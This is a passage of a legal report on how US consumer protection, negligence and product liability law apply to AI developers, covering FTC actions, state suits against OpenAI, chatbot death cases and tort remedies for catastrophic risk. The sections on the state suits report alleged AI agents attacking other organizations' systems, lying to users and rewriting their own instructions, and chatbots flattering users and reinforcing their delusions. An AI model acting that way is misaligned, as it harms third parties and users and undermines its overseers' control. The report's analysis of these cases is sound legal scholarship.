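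Rytr's subscribers could enter a few words and get a customer review with details they had not supplied. The FTC accused Rytr of giving subscribers the means to deceive other people, not of lying to subscribers itself. It also argued that the service was unfair because it had little legitimate use. Ferguson and the other Republican commissioner voted against the case. Ferguson objected that the complaint treated a tool as illegal because someone might misuse it.

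A year after the order became final, the FTC, under Ferguson, set it aside. It concluded that the original complaint had not described a violation of Section 5 and that the order burdened AI innovation. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House had told the commission to review its past orders for such burdens. Such FTC orders normally last 20 years, but the commission can reopen them, so a new majority did not need a court ruling or an act of Congress to set this one aside.

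The statute's text has not changed, but the FTC now applies it more narrowly. A seller still may not lie about what its AI can do. The maker of a general-purpose tool is now less likely to face FTC action when customers use the tool to deceive others. Those customers remain liable, since a 2024 FTC rule bans fake reviews whether a person or a program writes them.

The Supreme Court has also weakened Section 5 without changing its wording. The FTC had long used one provision of the FTC Act to recover money for consumers in court, but *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) held that the provision allows only injunctions. The FTC can still get money by slower routes, or when a company breaks an order or a specific rule. But a first violation of Section 5 often costs a company little, as in Workado's settlement.

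### The proposed statement on AI accuracy

On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement, required by Executive Order 14365, on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems. The vote was 2 to 0 (FTC, 2026). Trump had removed the commission's two Democratic members in March 2025.

The earlier cases mostly concerned exaggerated claims about what a product could do. Inside Privacy (2026), a blog by lawyers at Covington, points out that the new statement deals with the goals a developer designs a model to pursue. The statement's reasoning follows the three conditions for deception. AI companies have told customers, openly or by implication, that their systems try to give accurate answers and do what users ask. Customers reasonably believe this. A company that secretly steers a model toward some other goal may therefore mislead them about something that matters.

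One example in the statement is a developer that trains a model to correct what it believes are "historical injustices" when it answers factual questions. Ordinary AI errors, or "hallucinations", do not count as steering, but a company that understates how often they happen may still be deceiving its customers. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a company can avoid liability by disclosing its model's real aims. The disclosure has to be prominent and persistent, so a line in the terms of service may not be enough.

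In the statement, the FTC also rejects compliance with state law as a defense. It says federal law preempts any state law that requires a company to deceive its customers. Its main example is Colorado. The FTC argues that even the state's 2026 act pushes developers to alter their models, because it could make them liable when customers use the models in ways that discriminate. But the act limits developers' liability for uses they did not intend.

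A developer of software that scores job applicants might change it to give less weight to gaps in employment, to reduce its legal risk in Colorado, but still advertise the scores as the best available prediction of job performance. The FTC could call that advertising deceptive if the change made the predictions worse. But the developer can comply with both Section 5 and Colorado law if it explains the change on its sales page. The Colorado act doesn't require it to keep the change secret, which greatly weakens the claim that the two laws conflict.

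Arnold & Porter describes a subtler argument that the FTC could make. A state law can also be preempted if it obstructs a federal law's purpose, even if a company could obey both. The FTC might say that Colorado's liability rules encourage model changes that are too complicated to disclose properly. No court has ruled on this theory.

### Objections and the statement's status

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wants the FTC to withdraw the proposal. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. In a joint comment, EFF, Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future argue in detail that the First Amendment protects developers' decisions about what a model reads, what it optimizes for and how it responds. The Supreme Court recognized similar protection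 for the way social media platforms select and arrange posts in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024).

The groups compare the statement to a rule for newspapers, which tell readers that they aim to report the truth. If an agency decided that a newspaper had put ideology ahead of accuracy and ordered it to change its editing or print a disclaimer, few people would call that consumer protection. The usual remedy for a false advertisement is to stop running it, but under the statement a company might have to rebuild its product to match the FTC's reading of the advertisement.

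They also challenge the evidence about what consumers expect. The statement cites no survey or complaint data, and its footnotes show that companies make different promises. xAI markets its Grok chatbot as "truth-seeking", while Anthropic advertises Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure". A customer who compares these claims has some reason to think the companies designed their models with different aims. In *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, Fentonmiller (2026) makes the related criticism that the FTC did not identify one deceived consumer.

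Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to reply that it is targeting misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect. That reply is strongest when a company has made a specific promise. If a company advertised that it never adjusts answers for political reasons and then did so, the case would resemble the one against Workado. The reply is much weaker when the FTC has to infer a promise from the general idea that AI is useful.

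The comment period on the statement closed on July 31, 2026, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version. If it does, the statement will be guidance, which cannot bind courts or override a state law. After *Loper Bright*, judges also need not defer to the FTC's reading of Section 5. Developers may still change their products to avoid an investigation, which is one reason the three groups object to the statement's vague wording.

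A later commission could turn the same theory against the current administration's allies. The groups give the examples of a commission treating a model's answers on climate science or vaccine safety as deceptive, which they say they would also oppose. Section 5's text is therefore durable and has been enforced continuously, but part of what it prohibits depends on who sits on the commission. There is also a risk to the statute itself. Fentonmiller recalls that in 1978 the FTC proposed restricting television advertising of sugary foods to children, and Congress responded by cutting back the agency's powers.

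### State settlements

Every state has a consumer protection statute, most of them from the 1960s and 1970s. State attorneys general enforce these statutes and do not answer to the president. Two settlements, one reached by a Republican attorney general and one by a Democrat, show how they have applied these laws to AI.

In September 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarizes patient records for hospital staff. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination" rate of less than 1 in 100,000, and the state alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate. Supporting the figure with 95 percent confidence would take about 300,000 summaries without a severe error. A tester who found no severe errors in 1,000 summaries could conclude, at the same confidence level, only that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000, which is 300 times the advertised rate.

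Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. For five years, it must either explain how it calculates any such figure or have an independent auditor support the figure, and it must tell customers about known or foreseeable harmful uses. Texas thus used a general statute to obtain a detailed AI disclosure rule that binds only one company.

Massachusetts used both consumer protection law and lending discrimination law in its settlement with the student lender Earnest. The state objected to a model that considered the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, and to a rule that automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status. If a court or legislature ended disparate impact liability in lending, a state could still try to argue that such a model is an unfair practice, but this would be harder to win because the state would have to prove substantial injury.

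### Florida's suit against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a state court on June 1, 2026. Four of the ten counts in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) rest on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, and the others allege negligence, gross negligence, two kinds of product liability, fraud and public nuisance. The deception count accuses OpenAI of falsely claiming that ChatGPT is safe, can reliably carry out complex tasks, has human characteristics and goes through adequate safety testing.

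Florida's test for deception is close to the FTC's. The complaint cites OpenAI's slogan that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", which is clearly a representation and probably material to parents. It is less clear than in Workado's case that the claim is misleading. OpenAI can say that "helps" does not promise that no teenager will come to harm, and that the company did build protections. Florida has to persuade the court that a reasonable parent would take the slogan to mean that the chatbot does not suggest self-harm or violence, and that the chatbot sometimes does suggest them.

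Another count relies on a more specific federal law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which requires online services to get a parent's consent before they knowingly collect data from children under 13. Florida argues that violating the act is also an unfair practice under Florida law, rather than suing under the act itself. If Congress repealed the act, this count would lose most of its basis.

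Florida seeks up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and a violation counts as willful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The state alleges that tens of thousands of children under 13 in Florida use ChatGPT. If a court counted one violation for each of 20,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $200 million, or 200 times the maximum for a single violation of California's SB 53. But courts have considerable freedom in how they count violations and rarely impose the maximum.

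The parties first disputed which court should hear the case. According to Mealey's *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (2026), Florida called the arguments for federal court "frivolous" and an attempt at delay. By September 28 the state was again filing in the Highlands County court, where it asked for a temporary injunction, which would apply before trial.

According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), Florida wants the judge to order OpenAI to stop developing new models without independent safety guardrails, keep Florida minors off ChatGPT and stop misrepresenting the product's safety and accuracy. The chatbot would also have to stop using first-person language and prolonging conversations to keep people engaged. Florida cites incidents in which OpenAI's agents attacked or entered other organizations' systems, including those of Hugging Face and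 the RubyGems coding service. It adds that OpenAI has called for government limits: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists both the suit and the motion as undecided.

An order against false advertising would be routine. An order on how a chatbot speaks would face much the same First Amendment objection that EFF makes to the FTC's statement. The request about new models goes furthest, because it would use a general sales statute to control AI development. Both versions of the federal bill on frontier AI would leave generally applicable state laws in force. A Florida judge might therefore be able to restrict development even after Congress had stopped California from doing so through SB 53. OpenAI would probably argue that such an order amounts to AI regulation.

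In *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, argues that existing consumer protection, privacy and data security laws all apply to AI. It sees the suit as support for its view that "No law has an AI exemption". The statutes do cover AI, but that does not settle what a court will order under them.

### Eight more states

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages. All of the attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). OpenAI also faces dozens of private injury suits.

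The states' central claim is again that OpenAI promised safety and sold a harmful product. They say ChatGPT has encouraged suicide and violence, given dangerous medical advice and reinforced delusions. As evidence of misleading promises, they cite OpenAI's nonprofit origins, a pledge of computing power for safety research that they say it did not keep, and the age ratings of 12 and 13 that it claimed for its app. They also accuse OpenAI of designing the chatbot to make users dependent on it by flattering them and imitating emotion. A second set of claims concerns children's data, and Montana's suit includes claims under state privacy law.

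The main legal basis is each state's consumer protection statute, such as the Iowa Consumer Fraud Act or the Idaho Consumer Protection Act. These statutes generally allow a court to order a company to change its conduct, refund customers and pay civil penalties. Maximum penalties vary widely, with Iowa allowing up to $40,000 per violation and Idaho up to $5,000.

OpenAI responds that it has built protections for young users and keeps improving them. It told Levy (*Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026) that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. That average is weak evidence about the small number of heavy users at the center of the suits. The timing of the alleged incidents may help OpenAI more. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that they may all predate August, when the company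 introduced a teen version with stronger protections. In October, though, the watchdog group Common Sense Media reported that some of those protections did not work as intended.

### Safety promises and autonomous agents

The October suits also cover agents that hacked other companies, lied to users and rewrote their own instructions. A coalition of attorneys general was already investigating OpenAI in June (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026). After the attack on Hugging Face, Iowa led 15 states in demanding an explanation (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). That coalition said OpenAI might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). The Alabama Attorney General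 (2026) issued a subpoena on August 24.

Deception law fits these incidents only indirectly, because Hugging Face was not harmed by believing an advertisement. The states argue that OpenAI told the public it tested its systems adequately, and that the incidents show this was untrue. A developer that had promised nothing about testing would be harder to sue for deception over the same attack. A company can therefore reduce its legal exposure by promising less, as it can under SB 53, although customers may then trust it less.

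A claim of unfairness does not require the company to have made a promise, and Iowa has brought a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. But consumer protection statutes usually apply only to trade or commerce. Florida's, for example, covers advertising, offering and providing goods or services. The model that attacked Hugging Face was experimental, so OpenAI can argue that an internal test is not commerce. The EU's AI Act has a similar gap. The states could answer that OpenAI tests models in order to sell them and that the public bore the risk.

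OpenAI says it is reviewing its misaligned models and has found nothing close to the July incident. Idaho's complaint goes well beyond that incident and alleges "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". A court can rule on a claim about testing without deciding whether that allegation is true. It can compare what OpenAI said about its tests with the company's records, which the lawsuits give the states a way to demand.

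### What Meta agreed to

The eight suits resemble earlier state cases against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. In 2023, 42 attorneys general took action against the company, accusing it of designing its platforms to keep young people hooked while assuring the public that the platforms were safe. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add stronger protections for children. The settlement ended a trial and resolved claims by nearly every state.

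The payment is about 9 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue, three times the highest percentage the EU can impose for breaches of the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models. It also equals 18,000 maximum penalties under SB 53. The states had combined consumer protection claims with claims under the federal children's privacy statute, so the sum does not show what deception claims alone are worth. Nine states are pursuing OpenAI so far, and they have less bargaining power than the larger group that confronted Meta. More states could join if the first cases go well.

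Meta's settlement came almost three years after the 2023 suits. If the October cases against OpenAI take as long, they will end in the second half of 2029, and OpenAI will have replaced the models in dispute several times by then. Florida has requested a temporary injunction to try to avoid that delay.

Politicians in both parties support these suits, even where they disagree on federal AI policy. Idaho's attorney general, Raúl Labrador, opposed a federal ban on state AI laws in 2025. His office's *Attorney General Labrador Pushes Back Against Federal Overreach* quotes him as saying he would "never support" federal limits on how states protect their citizens within the Constitution. A year later he sued OpenAI under a statute that such a ban would probably have left in force.

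A settlement binds only the company that signs it. Meta quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar protections, and OpenAI has responded to the October suits by calling for policies that cover the entire AI industry, "not just one company". Suits under general law can therefore increase demand for AI-specific rules, because a company that has to accept restrictions will want its rivals to face them too.

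## Negligence and product liability suits over AI systems

Families and injured users have sued for damages over the same kinds of ChatGPT conversations that led nine attorneys general to sue OpenAI. Their suits rest mainly on negligence and product liability, which courts developed long before chatbots and which no agency can withdraw. Several have survived early challenges and some have settled, but no court appears to have entered a final judgment against a chatbot's developer for a death.

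### What a plaintiff has to prove

To win a negligence suit, a plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that it did not act as a reasonable company would have, that this failure caused her harm, and that the law compensates that type of harm. To prove causation, she must show that the harm would not have happened without the carelessness and that it was foreseeable enough that the defendant should pay for it.

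Under the negligence test Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, a precaution is required if it costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm. Suppose a chatbot developer could spend $5 million a year on a system that detects users in crisis and passes them to a trained person. If the system would prevent one death every two years, and a jury values a death at $12 million, the benefit is $6 million a year and leaving the system out is negligent. If it would prevent only one death every four years, the benefit is $3 million a year and leaving it out is reasonable.

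A design defect claim concerns the product, not the company's conduct. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. Many other states require the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design.

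These tests are hard to apply to a language model, as National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) discusses. An expert can point to a ladder's weak rung, but a chatbot's harmful answer comes from billions of learned numbers, and retraining the model to prevent it may change other answers. Plaintiffs therefore concentrate on features that a developer could remove separately. A petition filed with the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) lists ChatGPT's lasting memory of personal details, imitation of human empathy, flattery and tendency to prolong conversations. The same model without the memory feature would be an alternative design that a jury could understand.

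Lawyers usually plead several theories at once. *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a complaint by the plaintiffs' law firm Edelson, alleges negligence, design defect, failure to warn and negligent entrustment, which means giving something dangerous to a person who is likely to misuse it. If a judge rules that ChatGPT is not a product, the negligence claims can continue.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

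According to Ayanian's *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, American courts have typically treated software as a service, so strict product liability may not cover it. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software, but in the United States coverage depends on each state's courts.

The most influential ruling so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on the Character.AI app. She sued the company, its founders and Google. *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* reports that her claims included product liability, negligence, wrongful death and violations of Florida's deceptive practices statute.

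In May 2025, US District Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*). Under this approach, a missing age check is part of the app's design, while a character's opinion about death is expression. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) emphasizes that Conway looked at how the system worked and interacted with users, including its lack of safeguards.

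Design is harder to separate from content in a chatbot than in most products, because a chatbot's design determines what it writes. If a developer trains a model to agree with its users and the model then agrees with a user's delusion, a plaintiff can blame the training, and the developer can respond that the plaintiff is really objecting to the words.

Conway refused to let the defendants appeal before trial. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. No jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

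California's closest precedent went the other way. In the *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl of the Los Angeles Superior Court dismissed product liability claims against social media companies but let a negligence claim continue. In another California case, *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* (2023), a judge allowed a product claim simply because the plaintiffs had alleged that the Uber app was a product, though they would have to support this with evidence later. Until an appeals court decides the issue, each new judge can choose either approach.

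### Foreseeability and the user's own act

A company generally has no duty to control what other people do, but there are exceptions. In 1976 the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable steps to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. Plaintiffs want courts to recognize a comparable duty for chatbot companies.

A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI told a federal court that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

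That defense is weaker in the suits over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Michigan Public (2026) reports that seven suits in federal court in San Francisco allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and did not tell the authorities. A company that monitors its users may face more liability than one that does not, because monitoring gives it knowledge. A court could reduce this incentive not to monitor by holding that a developer of a widely used chatbot is careless if it does not monitor for violence at all.

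In the suicide cases, OpenAI can hardly deny that it knew of the general risk. In October 2025 it estimated that about 0.15 percent of its 800 million weekly users, or around 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. But this figure makes causation harder to prove in an individual case, because many of those people would have been in danger without ChatGPT.

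Courts traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation, with exceptions such as a hospital's failure to protect a patient. California asks whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the death, and Ayanian expects the answer to depend heavily on each case's facts. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and pulled him "deeper into a dark and hopeless place" (Los Angeles Times (2025)). OpenAI answered in November 2025 that Raine had been at risk before he used ChatGPT and that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

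Lawyers for the family of Mathias Habib, who died at 15, try to rule out other explanations by stressing that he had no history of mental health problems and that police found no family or emotional cause (Tech Justice Law (2026)). According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father said that "eudaimonia" and "flourishing", terms from Greek ethics, came up 32 times in three sessions. The repetition supports the claim that the conversations influenced him, but it doesn't establish that a safer design would have prevented his death.

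Causation may be easier to prove when a user follows specific medical advice. The parents of a 19-year-old student allege that ChatGPT gave him detailed advice on drug use and did not warn him about a lethal combination (Daily Journal, *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use*, 2026). In another suit, parents allege that ChatGPT wrote a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that kept their daughter alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). A medical expert could compare that schedule with standard practice.

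Juries can find that software caused psychological harm. A Los Angeles judge upheld a $6 million verdict for a young woman who said she became addicted to Meta's and Google's platforms as a child (Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). The case concerned feeds and other platform features, but like plaintiffs in chatbot suits, she had to separate the product's effect from everything else in her life.

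### The coordinated ChatGPT cases

On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy grouped 12 suits from across California into the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). One San Francisco judge handles the shared steps, such as the exchange of evidence, while each suit remains separate. OpenAI supported the request for coordination, but Raine's father and a bank representing another victim opposed it, according to the San Francisco Superior Court. Murphy's order paused all 12 suits until a judge took over, and it barred new challenges to the legal basis of the claims in the meantime.

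By August, Judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing the cases. He approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs, made up of four lead lawyers, a liaison and a six-member committee, and told them to avoid "undue disagreement or delay" (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)). The defendants now include Microsoft. Four more suits followed in October, and their lawyers expect them to join the group, Bernard and Hendrix report. The February and August orders organized the litigation and did not decide whether ChatGPT is defective. The cases do not appear to have a trial date.

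Two suits, one in the group and one in federal court, concern a murder-suicide in Greenwich, Connecticut. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. In the state suit, her estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified his "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her (Fortune (2025)). In the federal suit, his estate alleges that hundreds of hours of conversation convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him.

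OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause the second suit, *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation*, because it was so similar to the state suit. Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, he reasoned that whether ChatGPT caused Adams's death by encouraging delusions is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused Soelberg's suicide that way. OpenAI might also have known more about one risk than the other, which matters for the claim that it failed to warn.

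Hagens Berman, the law firm for Soelberg's estate, describes Seeborg's ruling as the denial of a motion to dismiss. That is accurate but could mislead, because Seeborg decided only that the federal case need not wait for the state one. He did not rule that the estate's claims were legally sound, whereas Conway had ruled that most of Garcia's were. The case is now before Judge William Orrick.

### Judgments over Air Canada's chatbot and Tesla's Autopilot

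The clearest final decision against a company over a chatbot concerned an airfare. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. According to its reply, he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline refused him the reduction because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation by its chatbot and awarded a customer C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. It saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. The decision does not bind other courts,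 and the lost money was far easier to trace to the chatbot than a suicide would be.

The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation after a journalist received a false statement from ChatGPT that Walters was accused of financial misconduct. In May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of a Georgia trial court issued a final ruling for OpenAI without a trial, according to Bar and Bench. She gave weight to OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT can be wrong, and the journalist had not believed the statement.

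The largest award came in a suit over Tesla's Autopilot driving system. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in his Model S when he bent down to look for his phone. The car ran through a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

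Tesla has appealed. On July 9, 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决*, 2026). If the court based the limit on only Tesla's $43 million share of the compensation, the total would fall from $243 million to about $172 million. If it used the whole loss of about $129 million, the $200 million in punitive damages would already be under the limit.

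The attorneys general argue that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had sued OpenAI for negligence and product liability five weeks earlier. He evidently supports using tort law against one AI company and limiting it against another, so political support for general duties can depend on the defendant.

The jury held Tesla partly responsible even though the driver had looked away from the road. That division of fault matters for chatbots because the user's own serious mistake did not excuse the manufacturer. Most similar suits never reach a jury. Tesla settled another Autopilot death case in September 2026 (Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026)).

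| Case | Position in December 2026 | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Final decision for the customer | C$812 |
| *Walters v. OpenAI* | Trial court judgment for OpenAI | None |
| *Benavides v. Tesla* | Jury verdict, under appeal | About $243 million |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Settled after a ruling that let most claims proceed | Undisclosed |
| *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation* | Pending; a judge refused to pause it | None |
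| *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* | Pending; organized but not decided | None |

### Section 230, free speech and contract terms

Section 230, the statute that defeated California's law on election deepfakes, protects against liability only for information that somebody else provides. A chatbot composes its own answers, so its developer probably counts as at least a partial author. The defense is stronger if the chatbot merely repeats a passage from a website. No appeals court has settled how to separate the two cases.

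Developers also invoke the First Amendment. Character Technologies argued that its users have a right to receive the chatbot's words, regardless of their source. Conway was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the output was speech. In the Florida State case, the widow argues that free speech does not protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Another federal judge ruled in August 2026 that algorithms predicting which posts will interest a child are not protected speech (Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*), but ranking posts is different from generating text, as a chatbot does.

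*Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) supports the developers. Two people became critically ill after relying on an encyclopedia to identify wild mushrooms. A federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to the book's ideas, partly because the threat of liability could discourage authors. It contrasted the book with aviation charts, which earlier rulings had treated as products, and suggested that software that fails to do its job might also be one. A chatbot that gives a wrong medication schedule resembles both the encyclopedia and the charts.

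The Section 230 and speech defenses conflict to some extent. If OpenAI claims an answer as its own protected expression, it will have a harder time arguing that someone else provided the information. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court used this reasoning to deny Section 230 protection for a platform's recommendations.

A company can also rely on its terms of use. OpenAI's terms have capped a user's recovery at the greater of $100 or a year's payments and required private arbitration for many disputes. In the Raine case, the company argued that the teenager had broken its rules by using ChatGPT without a parent's permission and evading its safeguards. These defenses do not always apply. Adams's estate can argue that she never agreed to any terms for the conversations that led to her death. Minors can usually cancel contracts, and California does not let a company contract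 out of liability for its own fraud or deliberate injury. In an antitrust case, a federal judge refused to send ChatGPT users' claims against Microsoft to arbitration (Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*).

### How legislatures narrow tort law

A legislature can exempt one industry from a general duty without repealing the duty for anyone else, so a duty that is safe from repeal can still lose much of its reach. Section 230 and the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act are two such exemptions.

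By the early 2000s, dozens of American cities had sued gun companies, arguing that their careless sales practices supplied guns to criminals. In 2005, Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which barred most suits over the criminal misuse of guns and required courts to dismiss those already pending. The duty of reasonable care stayed in force for everyone else, and earlier court decisions remained valid, but many victims of gun violence lost their claims.

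The exemption did not protect companies that knowingly broke a law on the sale or marketing of guns and caused the harm by doing so. Families of children killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School used this exception to sue the gunmaker Remington under Connecticut's unfair trade practices statute, and Remington's insurers paid $73 million in 2022. The families were thus able to use a general consumer protection law despite the immunity that Congress had written for one industry.

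An AI developer would benefit greatly from similar protection, since many of the harms it fears involve misuse by others. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would give developers that publish certain technical information immunity from some suits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would instead classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over defects. Each bill will lapse unless it passes before this Congress ends in January 2027.

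State lawmakers have also tried both to limit liability and to reinforce it. A Florida bill, SB 1616, would have limited manufacturers' liability for advanced driving systems and restricted punitive damages. It stalled in committee in March 2026 but could return in a later session, according to 凤凰网. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. This AI-specific rule reinforces a general duty and would block the argument that Air Canada made about its chatbot.

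### Losses larger than a company can pay

Tort law deters carelessness by making companies pay for the harm they cause, but a company cannot pay more than it owns. The economist Steven Shavell analyzed this limit in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a developer worth $200 billion releases a model with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing $2 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $2 billion a year, but the company's expected loss is only $200 million. The company has no financial reason to buy a safeguard costing $500 million a year that would remove the danger, although it would save society four times its cost.

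In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed that when an AI system causes a smaller harm that also reveals a risk of catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages for the larger risk. For example, a company might escape liability for $1.8 trillion of the damage from a catastrophe that has a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year, which is an expected $1.8 billion a year. If the same flaw has a 10 percent yearly chance of causing a $50 million accident first, punitive damages of $18 billion per accident would cover that amount, because 10 percent of $18 billion is $1.8 billion. The company would then have good reason to buy a safeguard against the flaw.

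Such an award would face a constitutional obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. Nine times $50 million is $450 million, or 2.5 percent of the calculated amount. Weil's supporters can cite *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 in actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm. But that harm would have fallen mostly on the plaintiff, while an AI catastrophe would threaten everyone. In 2007 the court also held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case.

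The calculation also depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the right award would fall from $18 billion to $180 million. Two careful experts could easily disagree by that much, and a jury would have to choose between them. Most states also reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so Weil's plan would probably need legislation in many of them.

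Cristian Trout proposes an alternative in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024). Developers would have to buy coverage from the government, with fees based on surveys of experts, so they would pay for the risk before any accident. This avoids the limits on punitive damages but needs a new AI-specific statute, which would have the same political weaknesses as other AI-specific statutes. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is a precedent. It requires American nuclear plants to carry private insurance and share the cost of a major accident, up to a total of about $16 billion, and caps their liability in exchange.

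Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey are more optimistic about existing law in RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024). They conclude that developers already face significant liability if they don't take adequate precautions, and that falling behind the industry's best safety practices could increase it substantially. On this view, published testing methods influence even companies that haven't adopted them, because a plaintiff can ask why the defendant did less. But they also find considerable uncertainty about liability for misuse by third parties, and expect states to differ. Developers can't respond precisely to a duty if they learn what it requires only after a lawsuit. Following best practices also doesn't enable a company to pay for damage that exceeds its assets.

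### Diffuse harm and late remedies

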